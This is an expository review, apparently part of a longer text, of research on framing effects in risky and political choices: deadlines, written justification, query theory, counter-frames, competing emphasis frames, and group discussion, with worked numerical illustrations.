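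Imposing a deadline is better than just timing people, because the experimenter causes the difference in speed. But a deadline can also increase framing effects when a single process makes the choice, with no separate intuitive system. Suppose the woman in the example reacts to the wording at once but needs a full second to work out the odds, and her preference for certainty affects her choice only after that. In the loss frame, the gamble leads by 30 points after one second. If she has to choose then, she follows the frame and gambles, but if she can continue, the sure option catches up and leads by 60 points after 5.5 seconds.

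Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a single process with shifting attention could explain their results. Evidence-accumulation models can also include two systems. In *A Dual-process Model of Framing Effects in Risky Choice*, for example, the rate of accumulation depends partly on the mode of thinking. Larger framing effects under time pressure therefore don't show how many systems there are.

Extra time could reduce framing effects without improving people's reasoning. The first response that comes to mind might fade if people don't act on it, and a slower one might replace it. Deliberation would then help when the first response was bad and hurt when it was good. A pause should therefore weaken the effect of the wording without making people better at picking the option that is worth more on average. If extra time instead lets people calculate, it should do both. The letter load in Hinson's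 experiment roughly halved people's sensitivity to the gamble's average value, so it did more than stop them from suppressing a first response. But loading people's memory is not simply the opposite of giving them more time, so this result is only indirect evidence about what extra time does.

Two-response experiments, which are common in research on reasoning, could help here. Participants answer quickly, usually under a deadline, and then reconsider the same problem at their own pace. To study framing, researchers would show each person only one frame and compare the framing effect in first answers with the effect in final ones. People tend to stand by an answer they have just given, but a comparison group that gives only a slow answer would show how much the first answer influenced the final one. None of the time-pressure or load experiments described here used this design.

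### Haste, ordinary speed and reflection

The one-second experiments mostly compare rushed choices with choices made at an ordinary pace, which in this task is about two seconds, a time few people would call deliberation. With no deadline, the framing effect was still 19 points among the students in Irvine and 12 points among those in Toronto.

The formula that divides people into those who follow their first reaction and those who override it shows how little the comparison reveals about slow thought. Suppose that nobody in the Irvine experiment had time to override a first reaction under the one-second limit, so FE(fast) is 34 points. The unhurried effect of 19 points is then

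19 = (1 − r) × 34 + r × FE(slow)

where r is the share of unhurried choices in which people overrode their first reaction. If slow thought removes framing completely, FE(slow) is 0 and r is about 44%. But if people thought slowly about every choice, r is 100% and FE(slow) is 19 points. The same data fit a world in which reflection cures framing whenever people bother with it, and one in which everybody reflects and a substantial framing effect remains.

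Finding out which is closer to the truth requires a group that takes longer than usual as well as one that rushes. Lawson and colleagues included both in their experiment, and people who decided slowly were no more consistent than those who decided at an ordinary pace. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the extra half minute that academics spent reflecting did not reduce the influence of the frame.

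## Asking people to give reasons

People with extra time can use it to think about the option they already prefer. Asking them to write down their reasons at least gives them a task. Several researchers in the 1990s reported that this reduced framing effects, and others soon cited the result as settled. LeBoeuf and Shafir reviewed those experiments and found the evidence weaker than people believed. In their own work, students chose in line with the frame whether or not they wrote down their reasons.

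### Free justification

Miller and Fagley (1991) showed each person one frame of the disease problem and of several money gambles, and asked half the participants to write reasons for their choices. Two problems produced a framing effect only among people who gave no reasons, and a third did only among people who gave them, so writing reasons seems to have removed two effects and created another. Several other problems showed no framing effect in either group, so the experiment is a poor test of whether giving reasons removes framing effects.

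Takemura reported in 1994 that people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In his 1993 experiment, 54% of those who gave a justification gambled in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame. He didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people gambled under both wordings. By the usual measure, it is an effect of 27 points, almost exactly the size Kühberger gives as typical for the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly reject Takemura's criterion.

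Writing reasons also takes time, which could change choices by itself. Takemura's *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision*, an earlier experiment with 114 people, found the usual reversal among people who thought briefly but not among those who thought for longer. Takemura again reported the effect by what most people chose, so a sizable gap between the frames could have remained without a reversal.

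Sieck and Yates (1997) found that justification reduced framing in the disease problem, but only when participants contemplated it for 50 minutes before choosing. An 18-point gap between the frames remained, and Sieck and Yates didn't report whether it was statistically reliable. The reduction is hard to interpret because, during the long wait, people may have worked out the other description for themselves, or lost focus and partly forgotten the wording.

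Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990) asked all participants to explain their choices in writing and still found framing effects, so giving reasons doesn't always prevent them. Neither study had a comparison group, so we can't tell whether giving reasons made the effects smaller.

Later evidence is just as divided. Lee and Lee (2009) found that a framing effect in a problem about lives disappeared among people who had to base their choice on reasons. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, list several more successes, among them a 2011 experiment by Vieider in which asking people to justify or elaborate worked better than paying them. They also list failures, including one with public managers.

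The fairest reading is that free justification sometimes shrinks a framing effect, for reasons nobody has pinned down.

### How elaboration can enlarge the effect

Igou and Bless (2004), in *More thought*, reported the opposite result from three experiments with scenarios like the disease problem. Framing effects were largest when people spent more time on the decision, either because they had longer to think or because they were more motivated to think. In the journal version, *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), people were more motivated because they expected to answer for their decisions. This is similar to asking for a rationale, but it made framing effects bigger.

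Igou and Bless explain this by what people add to a description as they think about it. "200 people will be saved" leaves out details such as who the 200 are, whether the program might save a few more, and what happens to everyone else. People can answer quickly without these details, but if they think for longer they have to supply some of them, and what comes to mind tends to fit the wording. They may imagine families reunited after reading "saved," or funerals after reading "400 people will die." Thinking for longer therefore gives them more material that favors the same option.

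If this is right, extra thought should not enlarge framing effects when people have little to fill in. Igou and Bless found that it enlarged them only when people had to add information to the scenario. Contextual cues that reduced this need prevented the increase. DeKay's experiment also fits, since more than half of the ordinary effect disappeared when he stated both halves of every outcome.

One of the three experiments only measured decision time, as an indicator of how much people had thought, and people who take longer may differ in other ways. The other two manipulated time and accountability, so they are better evidence that thinking caused the increase. But their results conflict with Takemura's result for decision time and with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, in which an extra half minute of reflection made no detectable difference. Differences in how much the scenarios left people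 to imagine might explain some of this conflict, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The type of decision may also matter. In two studies, *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* found that high involvement in a decision increased the framing effect in emotional choices about human lives but reduced it in more rational choices.

### Query theory and the order of reasons

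Query theory, which dates from 2007, gives a more exact account of how giving reasons could strengthen a framing effect or weaken it. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, applied it to the disease problem. The theory has four steps:

1. People evaluate a choice by searching memory for reasons, first for one option and then for the other.
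2. The wording influences which option they start with. A certain rescue is attractive, so readers of the gain frame start with reasons for the sure program. Certain deaths are repellent, so readers of the loss frame start with reasons for the gamble.
3. Reasons that come to mind early interfere with the recall of reasons for the other side, so the second search turns up fewer.
4. People choose the option with more reasons in its favor.

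On this account, people who write out reasons for a choice carry out the biased search more thoroughly. Their list of reasons can be one-sided even if every reason on it is sincere and sensible.

Wall and colleagues tested this by having people type their thoughts one at a time before choosing, then label each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of either program. They changed the number of lives at stake to 720, so the sure program, A, saved 240 people and let 480 die. Suppose that two participants listed these thoughts:

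| Order | Reader of "240 people will be saved" | Reader of "480 people will die" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 people are certain to live (favors A) | I can't accept 480 deaths (favors B) |
| 2 | B might save nobody (favors A) | With B, maybe nobody dies (favors B) |
| 3 | I don't want to gamble with lives (favors A) | But B could kill all 720 (favors A) |
| 4 | B could save everyone (favors B) | A gives up on most of them (favors B) |

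Two scores summarize each list. The balance of thoughts is the number favoring the sure program minus the number favoring the gamble, which is 3 − 1 = +2 for the first reader and 1 − 3 = −2 for the second. The order score is

2 × (median position of thoughts for the gamble − median position of thoughts for the sure program) / number of thoughts

The first reader's score is 2 × (4 − 2)/4 = +1, the highest possible, because every thought for the sure program came before the one for the gamble. The second reader's score is 2 × (2 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Neither list contains anything false, and either reader could have written either list.

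In the first experiment, with 170 people in the analysis, 71% chose the sure program in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 16 percentage points. The average balance of thoughts was +1.18 in the gain frame and +0.41 in the loss frame. The average order scores were 0.40 and 0.14, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a statistical model, the balance and order of thoughts together accounted for about 10 of the 16 points.

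Another experiment replaced the unnamed disease with Ebola and the victims with children. It also added photographs, a child recovering in bed for the gain frame and a child's coffin for the loss frame. The framing effect was 30 points, and the thoughts accounted for about 15 of them. Because the photographs made the frames differ in more than wording, the size of this effect is weak evidence about ordinary equivalence frames.

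These results don't show that the order of thoughts caused the choices. Someone who leans toward the sure program for any reason will probably mention its advantages first. To test for a causal effect, experimenters have to control the order.

### Starting with the other side

In two further experiments with more than 1,100 people, Wall and colleagues asked everyone to list reasons for both programs. Half began with the program that the frame favored (the "natural" order) and half with the other program (the "unnatural" order). In the gain frame, for example, people in the unnatural order had to argue for the gamble before the sure program.

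The framing effect was much smaller in the unnatural order. The published regression results correspond to the following effects, shown next to those from the experiments in which people listed thoughts freely:

| Scenario | Thoughts in any order | Favored side first | Other side first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 16 points | About 41 points | About 17 points |
| Ebola with photographs | 30 points | About 38 points | About 15 points |

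Having to consider both sides therefore did not in itself protect people from framing effects, and the result depended on which side they considered first. People in the natural order wrote down reasons for the option the frame disfavored, as instructed, and still showed framing effects of around 40 points.

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers and found the same pattern across risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices between options with several attributes. Frames shifted the order of people's thoughts (*d* = 0.34, 11,202 people). Manipulating that order cut the effect of frames on choices from 0.92 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.09) to 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Two of the four authors,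 Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, helped develop query theory and also worked on the disease-problem experiments.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.39 probably overstates how much the instruction would reduce the framing effect in someone thinking normally. On the same scale, the two controlled-order experiments by Wall and colleagues give about 0.97 and 0.91 for the natural order and 0.39 and 0.34 for the unnatural one. The meta-analytic figure of 0.92 therefore looks like the effect among people told to start with the favored side, who may be more biased than people given no such instruction. It is well above the 0.60 typical of the disease problem.

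Averaged over the two scenarios, the framing effect was about 23 points when people listed thoughts freely, 40 when they began with the favored side and 16 when they began with the other. The 7-point reduction from free listing is small enough to be chance. The 17-point increase is harder to dismiss as chance, but both comparisons are between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups. Randomly assigning people to list thoughts freely, begin with the favored side or begin with the other side would show how much of the benefit is real.

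The unnatural order shrank the framing effect but didn't reverse it, as it should have if only the order of reasons mattered. Wall and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the natural order to be hard to suppress. People read the problem before they follow the instruction, so the reasons its wording suggests may still come to mind first. Frames may also affect choices in some way that doesn't involve reasons. Composto and colleagues found that the order and content of thoughts only partly explained the effect of frames on choices, which is consistent with both explanations.

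Reported emotion doesn't seem to be the missing part. In the Ebola experiments, people rated 19 emotions before and after choosing, and changes in these ratings didn't predict their choices. The emotional tone of their written thoughts about each program did predict their choices, but it added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included the order and balance of those thoughts. However, the second ratings came after the choice, when a brief feeling could already have passed.

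### Prompts that improve reasoning

Much of the advice to slow down or explain oneself rests on experiments about other kinds of error. Isler and colleagues compared five ways of making people reflect, with 1,748 participants in Britain. They scored them on a second version of the Cognitive Reflection Test that depends less on arithmetic. One of its questions is what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. (The tempting answer is first.)

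Asking people to justify each answer raised scores by a *d* of 0.47 compared with no intervention. A short training exercise about three common biases raised them by 0.52, and combining the two was no better than either alone. Asking people to think for at least 20 seconds had no detectable effect, and neither did having them write about a time when careful reasoning had paid off. But 45% of the people in the 20-second group answered at least one of the four questions before the time was up, so a delay they couldn't skip might have worked better.

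Justifying an answer can help with the race problem, because someone who tries to explain why passing the runner in second place puts them first will probably notice that another runner is still ahead. It can't help in this way with the disease problem, which contains no such mistake.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, left most framing problems out of their experiment because they wanted questions with a correct answer, and no attitude to risk is correct for a given frame. Their 1,706 participants answered problems in statistical reasoning, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Accuracy was 52.2% among people told to give their first answer, 58.9% among people given no special instructions and 61.6% among people told to reflect deeply. The difference between the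 last two groups was statistically reliable in only some versions of the analysis.

Knowing the relevant rule mattered far more. On an earlier day, participants had answered simple questions that tested each rule without a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the group with no special instructions, people who had answered both questions for a rule incorrectly solved 26.5% of the matching problems, while those who had answered both correctly solved 68.5%. For a framing problem, the relevant rule is preference invariance, which people have no occasion to use if they have seen only one description.

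### Warnings and instructions to look further

Warning people that wording can sway them has much the same weakness as asking them to think harder. They learn that something may be wrong, but not what the other wording would have been. Knowing about framing effects did not reliably protect the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. Isler and colleagues used bias training that also warned people about errors, but they didn't test it on framing.

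More specific instructions have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's advice to look for counterarguments and other descriptions didn't shrink the effect, but participants didn't have to write the arguments down and weren't told which side to start with. Simon, Fagley and Halleran had participants restate the options in writing for a friend, which removed the effect only among people high in need for cognition. Wall and colleagues controlled both the writing and the starting point, and found a clear difference in both experiments.

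The evidence therefore supports telling people to start with reasons for the option the frame disfavors, rather than letting them justify their choice freely and start with whatever reasons the wording suggests. But the experimenters knew which option each frame favored. Someone who has read only that 200 people will be saved doesn't know this, and the closest they can come on their own is to argue first against the option they are inclined to choose. Most people in the 1981 experiment would then have argued against the option their frame favored, but the 28% who gambled in the gain frame would have started with the reasons that frame makes prominent.

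Such an exercise could still reduce the measured effect even if nobody chose better. Suppose that arguing against their own inclination led a fifth of the students in each group to switch. Gambling would rise from 28% to about 37% in the gain frame and fall from 78% to about 67% in the loss frame, cutting the framing effect from 50 points to 30. The effect would shrink by the same amount if a randomly chosen fifth of each group switched without thinking about the problem.

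## Showing people the opposing frame

An experimenter can show people the opposing frame instead of leaving them to work it out themselves, and in politics an opponent usually does this. Seeing the opposing frame takes no extra effort, so it could reduce framing effects where instructions to think harder have failed.

### One test, four conditions

The political scientist James Druckman tested this with equivalence frames in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave 580 people four problems, including the disease problem, each with a positive and a negative description. Each person chose under one of four conditions.

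| Condition | What people met before choosing | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | One description, considered alone | Large |
| Counter-frame | One description and then its opposite, considered alone | Small and not statistically significant |
| Same-frame group | One description, discussed with people who had read the same one | Reduced, but less reliably than in mixed groups |
| Mixed-frame group | One description, discussed in a group where others had read the opposite one | Reduced more reliably |

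Druckman estimated how likely people were to choose mostly the options that negative descriptions favor, such as gambling when the disease problem mentions deaths. Among people who saw only one frame, the predicted probability was 0.47 with negative descriptions and 0.12 with positive ones, a gap of 0.35. Among people who also saw the opposing frame, the gap was 0.07.

These gaps aren't on the same scale as the framing effects for single problems. Suppose that "mostly" means at least three choices out of four, and that a person has the same probability p of making the negative choice each time. Then

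P(mostly negative) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

which equals 0.47 when p is about 0.60 and 0.12 when p is about 0.34. The framing effect on a single problem would be about 25 points, close to the usual figure. By the same reasoning, a gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 5 points.

Some of the framing effect could well have remained after people saw the opposing frame, even though the gap of 0.07 was not statistically significant. If the four conditions were about equal in size, each had around 145 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from roughly −0.08 to 0.22. But the drop from 0.35 to 0.07 is too large to attribute to chance, and no instruction to reflect has reduced the effect as much in an experiment of this kind.

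DeKay's fully described options included the opposing frame, and an effect of about ten points remained. Five points and ten points are compatible given the size of Druckman's sample, so the safest estimate is that the opposing frame removes most of the effect but not all of it.

### First word or last word

Once everyone has seen both descriptions, "framing effect" has to mean something slightly different. The groups no longer differ in what they have read, only in what they read first. If a is the share of people who go along with the first frame and b is the share who go along with the last one, then

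FE = a − b

A 7-point effect could mean that 7% of people stuck with the first frame and everybody else ignored the order. It could also mean that 30% followed the first frame and 23% followed the last, in which case more than half the sample would still have chosen based on the wording.

Druckman ran a follow-up to test whether people merely follow the last frame they hear. He showed people a frame again after they had seen its opposite. If they followed the latest frame, seeing it again should have shifted their choices toward it, but the percentages hardly differed (54% against 53%). So b was probably not large in the main experiment, and if b was small, a small a − b implies that a was small too.

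People in other studies stuck with the first frame even after seeing the second, probably because they had to answer twice. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students had already chosen a program when they saw the second description, and Lawson and colleagues asked for an answer under each description even when both were on the page. Someone who has already chosen the sure program may choose it again to stay consistent. Druckman's participants chose only once, after reading both versions, so they had no earlier answer to defend. A counter-frame is therefore likely to work better if people see it before they are asked to decide.

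### Agreement among people who read the same thing

Comparing the mixed-frame and same-frame groups shows how much of the benefit came from the opposing description and how much from discussion. Same-frame groups could discuss the problem for as long as mixed groups, but nobody in them introduced the other wording, and their framing effect shrank less reliably. Druckman and Nelson found a similar contrast with emphasis frames.

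Same-frame discussion did help one subgroup, people with both relevant training and a high need for cognition. These traits made no such difference for people who worked alone. Perhaps people with both traits can reconstruct the missing description but do so only when others ask for an explanation. Mixed groups already had both descriptions, so they didn't need this skill. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns a small subgroup and, like the subgroup results of Simon, Fagley and Halleran, needs testing in a larger sample.

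More troublingly, Druckman found that people who had discussed a problem with others who had read the same frame became more confident in the choices that the frame favored. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because they had all started from the same wording. But their confidence must have seemed reasonable to them, since several people had considered the question and come to the same conclusion.

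### When the opposing frame is a different reason

With emphasis frames, the opposing frame can raise a consideration the reader hadn't thought of. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that researchers had nearly always studied emphasis frames one at a time, whereas in politics people usually hear from both sides.

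They tested this in survey experiments. In one, they asked respondents whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a public rally. Support was 85% when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech and 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence, a framing effect of 40 percentage points. In another, they asked about government spending on the poor, describing it either as giving poor people a chance to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. In both experiments, some respondents heard the two opposing frames together.

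People who heard both frames answered in line with their existing values. Those who generally put liberty above order tended to allow the rally, and those who put order first tended to refuse it. Hearing only one frame had drawn many people away from the position their values implied.

The comparison with values matters because the average alone would be uninformative. Suppose that nobody reacts against a frame, and that 45% of people would allow the rally under either wording, 15% would refuse under either, and 40% would follow the frame. Suppose also that hearing both frames brings support to 65%, halfway between the two results. Half of the 40% must then be saying yes. They might be the half who care most about free speech, in which case the competing frames have helped people work out what they think. Or everyone in the 40% might be undecided and answering roughly at random. Support would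 be 65% in either case, so we can only distinguish them by checking how people's answers relate to their values.

### Why equal frames balance and unequal ones don't

Chong and Druckman, who developed the main theory of competing frames, use a simple model of attitudes:

Attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is how favorable the policy looks on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight of that consideration, with the weights adding up to 1. An emphasis frame changes the weights. It can shift a person's attitude by making free speech count for more, even if their evaluation of free speech stays the same.

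Suppose a voter rates the rally +0.8 on free speech, −0.6 on safety and −0.4 on the cost of policing it. The weights below are invented to show what the model implies.

| What the voter hears | Weight on speech | Weight on safety | Weight on cost | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Free speech | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.28 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
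| Both, equally strong | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Both, free speech stronger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.14 |

Hearing two equally strong frames brings the voter close to where she started, but not all the way. She began slightly opposed and ended up neutral because neither speaker mentioned the cost of policing, so she now gives it less weight. Competition corrects the balance between the considerations that the two sides mention, but if neither side has any interest in raising a third, hearing both will lead the voter to give that one less weight. When one frame is stronger, the voter stays on the side it supports.

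In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested frames of unequal strength on adults and college students. The issues were an extremist group's right to hold a rally and a proposal to manage urban growth. They first had other people rate possible frames for persuasiveness. For urban growth, the strong arguments were preserving open space (in favor) and economic cost (against). The weak arguments were building a sense of community (in favor) and doubt about whether voters were competent to decide such matters (against). They then varied which frames participants saw, in what combination and how often.

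Opposing strong frames largely offset each other. When people heard a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong frame had more influence on their opinions, even if the weak frame was repeated. Sometimes hearing both left people further from the weak frame's position than hearing the strong frame alone would have. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not remove it.

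This qualifies Sniderman and Theriault's result without contradicting it. Nearly everyone recognizes free speech and public safety as strong considerations, so their experiment set two frames of similar strength against each other. In many real disputes, one frame is stronger. In James Gibson's *A Sober Second Thought* (1998), interviewers in Russia argued against whatever position a respondent had taken on the rights of a disliked group, and tolerant people were easier to talk into intolerance than intolerant people were to talk into tolerance. In a debate on such a question, the intolerant side would have more influence even if both sides had equal time.

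Chong and Druckman's theory also links counter-frames to deliberation. In their account, a consideration affects a person's opinion if the person understands it, has it in mind and judges it relevant. A lone frame can succeed just by bringing a consideration to mind, since an unmotivated reader may never ask whether it is relevant. Hearing two conflicting frames gives even that reader a reason to ask. Counter-frames may therefore be a cause of deliberation as well as an alternative to it. This would fit the finding that weak frames backfire, since people must evaluate an argument to be put off by its weakness.

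### The gap between the two frames

Most experiments present competing frames minutes apart or on the same page, but a voter may hear them weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman reported two experiments on frames separated by time, one about urban growth and the other about the Patriot Act, which widened U.S. surveillance after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The competing frames for the Patriot Act were the threat of terrorism and the loss of civil liberties.

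When people heard opposing frames together, the frames cancelled each other out, as before. When the frames were days or weeks apart, most people's opinions reflected the more recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. For example, if each frame moves support by 12 points, and half of the first frame's effect fades before people hear the second, support ends up 6 points in the second frame's direction.

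- Both on the same day: 12 − 12 = 0
- The favorable frame first, the unfavorable one later: 6 − 12 = −6
- The unfavorable frame first, the favorable one later: −6 + 12 = +6

Everyone has now heard the same two arguments, but the order alone produces a 12-point difference in favor of the one heard last. This difference is as large as the effect of one frame when people first hear it.

People who processed the messages deliberately, forming a view as they went, had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman encouraged deliberate processing by asking some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Other participants rated how dynamic each statement's language was, which requires reading the statement but not taking a position on it.

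This finding complicates the claim that deliberation reduces framing effects. People who thought carefully about a message were less likely to be swayed by a later one, but the opinion they held on to was one the first frame had helped to form. The two frames would have balanced if they had arrived together. Because the opposing frame came later, it corrected the careful thinkers least. Their opinions still depended on the order of the messages, but they favored the earlier message while everyone else favored the later one. An average over both groups could hide these order effects entirely.

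In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman found that the success of a late counter-frame depends on how strongly people already hold their opinions, so a strategy that works on someone with a weak opinion can fail on someone with a strong one. A counter-frame that arrives after repeated exposure to one side may do little to change people's opinions.

### Who supplies the second frame

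In these studies, the experimenter makes sure that everyone reads the counter-frame. Outside the laboratory, someone has to want to provide it, and the audience has to listen and believe them. *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) examined whether belief in the source matters. One experiment attributed the same frames about aid to the poor to either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. Another attributed a report on a Ku Klux Klan rally to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames moved opinions only when they came from the credible source.

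The same must apply to a counter-frame. If a trusted newspaper supplies the first frame and a tabloid supplies the reply, people will see both sides but keep the view the newspaper gave them. They are often right to do so, since a source's record is evidence about whether the consideration it stresses is real. But people can also distrust a source for bad reasons, and then even a sound reply won't change their minds.

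A single speaker who gives both descriptions has a different effect from two rivals who give one each. On Sher and McKenzie's information leakage account, a speaker who chooses "saved" over "die" hints at a recommendation. A doctor who quotes both the survival rate and the mortality rate gives no such hint, whereas two doctors who quote one each give conflicting advice, and the patient must decide which of them to trust. Druckman's counter-frame condition is closer to the doctor who quotes both, so the absence of a hint could explain some of its success.

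Emphasis frames often carry facts as well as emphasis. The title of Leeper and Slothuus's working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions* (2015), states their position. If they are right, many counter-frames work because they tell people something new. A reader who learns that a growth plan would raise housing costs has a good reason to change her mind, and she could not have learned that fact by thinking longer about open space.

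### Competition across 138 experiments

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, provides the broadest evidence on political frames. Overall, framing had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on their behavior. Effects were small in experiments where frames competed, which Amsalem and Zoizner regard as more realistic. On a question that splits people evenly, a medium effect moves about 20 people in 100 and a small one about 8.

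Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that elites have only limited power to sway citizens by framing issues, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose. The evidence for the conclusion about elites is good. Framing effects shrink when the other side replies and barely change what people do, so it would be hard to base a campaign on them.

A small net effect is not enough to show that people are competent. Two opposing frames will produce one whether people weigh both arguments carefully or are pushed one way and then the other without using any judgment. Researchers also did not randomly assign issues and samples to the competitive experiments in this literature, so those may differ from the one-sided experiments in more than competition. The negligible effect on behavior is ambiguous too. It could mean that people are sensible when something is at stake, but it could also arise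 because most political attitudes have little influence on behavior, however people formed them.

### Whether the middle is a better place to be

With equivalence frames, a counter-frame makes people's choices depend less on how the options happen to be worded, as preference invariance requires, but it doesn't make those choices more correct.

There is no such standard for emphasis frames. Sniderman and Theriault check whether an opinion is consistent with a person's own values, which is a reasonable test of whether the opinion is really that person's, but not of whether it is well informed. Someone can match an answer to a general principle without considering the case at hand, and the principle may itself come from frames heard over many years. Chong and Druckman also warn that a frame can be strong, meaning that people find it persuasive, because it exaggerates or plays on fear, so the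 frame that wins a fair contest need not be the better argument.

A counter-frame can make opinions worse when one side has a weaker case. Derek Koehler (2016) demonstrated a version of this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He told people how many experts in a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side, so they saw both frames at the same time and in equal measure. They were less able to tell the issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided than people who saw only the counts, even though they still had the exact numbers in front of them.

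## Group discussion and citizens' forums

Outside the laboratory, people often hear the other side of an issue from people they talk to. Conversation seems well suited to weakening a frame because it makes people give reasons and may raise considerations they hadn't thought of. But people who talk mostly to readers of the same newspaper exchange reasons without hearing new considerations.

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had 261 participants read an article about campaign finance reform, which would limit money in elections. One version stressed that such limits might restrict free speech, and the other that they might curb the power of special interests. Some participants gave their opinion right after reading. Others first talked in groups, either with people who had read the same version or with readers of both.

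| Conversation before giving an opinion | Difference in support between the two articles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| With readers of the same article | 0.67 points |
| In a mixed group | 0.15 points |

About nine tenths of the framing effect remained after people talked with others who had read the same article, but only one fifth remained after they talked in a mixed group. Druckman's 2004 experiment with equivalence frames had a similar pattern, which is useful support because this experiment is fairly small for comparing the two kinds of group, the comparison that matters most. If the six sets of readers were about equal in size, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (common on seven-point scales), the difference between the two framing effects (0.67 and 0.15 points) would have a standard error of about 0.45, almost as large as the difference itself.

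The averages also don't reveal what happened in the mixed conversations. Perhaps readers of the free-speech article learned about special interests and weighed both concerns. Or perhaps people just moved toward the rest of their group. Suppose that everyone moves a fraction k of the way from their own opinion to the group's average. In a group that read one article, the average stays where it was, so the framing effect doesn't change. In a group with equal numbers of each kind of reader,

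FE(after) = (1 − k) × FE(before)

and 0.15 = (1 − k) × 0.75 gives k = 0.8. People who moved most of the way to the group average, without considering anyone's argument, would therefore produce nearly the same three results. Sniderman and Theriault's test, which checks whether people's answers match their values, could help tell the two apart.

Druckman and Nelson found that the effects of the articles had faded when they followed up ten days later. A mixed conversation is therefore most useful to someone who has to act soon after reading, such as a voter who sees a one-sided article just before an election.

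They also found that politically knowledgeable people were more affected by the frame, once they controlled for how habitually people form opinions. Knowledgeable people already understand why free speech or special interests might matter, so an article can lead them to give more weight to either concern. But many of them also have firm opinions, which are harder to change. A study that measures only knowledge combines these opposing effects and may find no relationship between knowledge and framing.

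### Groups that have to agree

Juries, committees and boards usually have to agree on one opinion, whereas Druckman and Nelson's participants could leave the conversation with different ones. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed experiments on whether such groups are more or less biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 kinds of bias. The studies showed no general pattern, though groups increased a bias somewhat more often than they reduced it.

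The framing studies in the review also had conflicting results. Neale and three colleagues found in 1986 that groups were less susceptible to framing than individuals, while McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel found in 1987 that groups were more susceptible. In *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) had people choose alone and then as a group, under either the same frame or the opposite one. In their version of the disease problem, groups that kept the same frame showed a larger effect than individuals, at least in the gain frame, and groups that switched frames showed a smaller one. Results varied across their four scenarios, which may be why Kerr and colleagues list the study as showing no group effect in one place and a larger bias in another.

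In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) had people read one of two versions of a choice between a risky and a risk-free option. They chose alone, then considered the same problem or a related one in groups whose members had read either the same version or different versions. The same-version groups became more extreme, which enlarged the framing effect, while the mixed groups converged and the effect fell to zero.

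That absence of a framing effect may be partly automatic. If a group with equal numbers of gain-frame and loss-frame readers makes one decision, that decision counts equally for both kinds of reader, so there can be no gap between them, however the group reaches its decision.

Most of these experiments put strangers together. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, instead recruited 34 existing groups of three, mainly from student clubs and workplaces in New York. In the problem they were given, West Nile virus threatened 600 students at Columbia University. In 18 of the groups, members chose alone before they met. The other 16 groups saw the problem for the first time together. Everyone in a group had the same frame throughout.

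| Who chose | Chose risky, gain frame | Chose risky, loss frame | FE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before meeting | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| The same people as groups | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Groups new to the problem | 60% | 83% | 23 |

Milch and colleagues describe the framing effect as medium-sized for individuals and small for groups, with correlations between frame and choice of 0.40 and 0.27. But the individuals' percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.32, so the two effects were closer than reported. With only 34 groups, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest increase or decrease in the effect.

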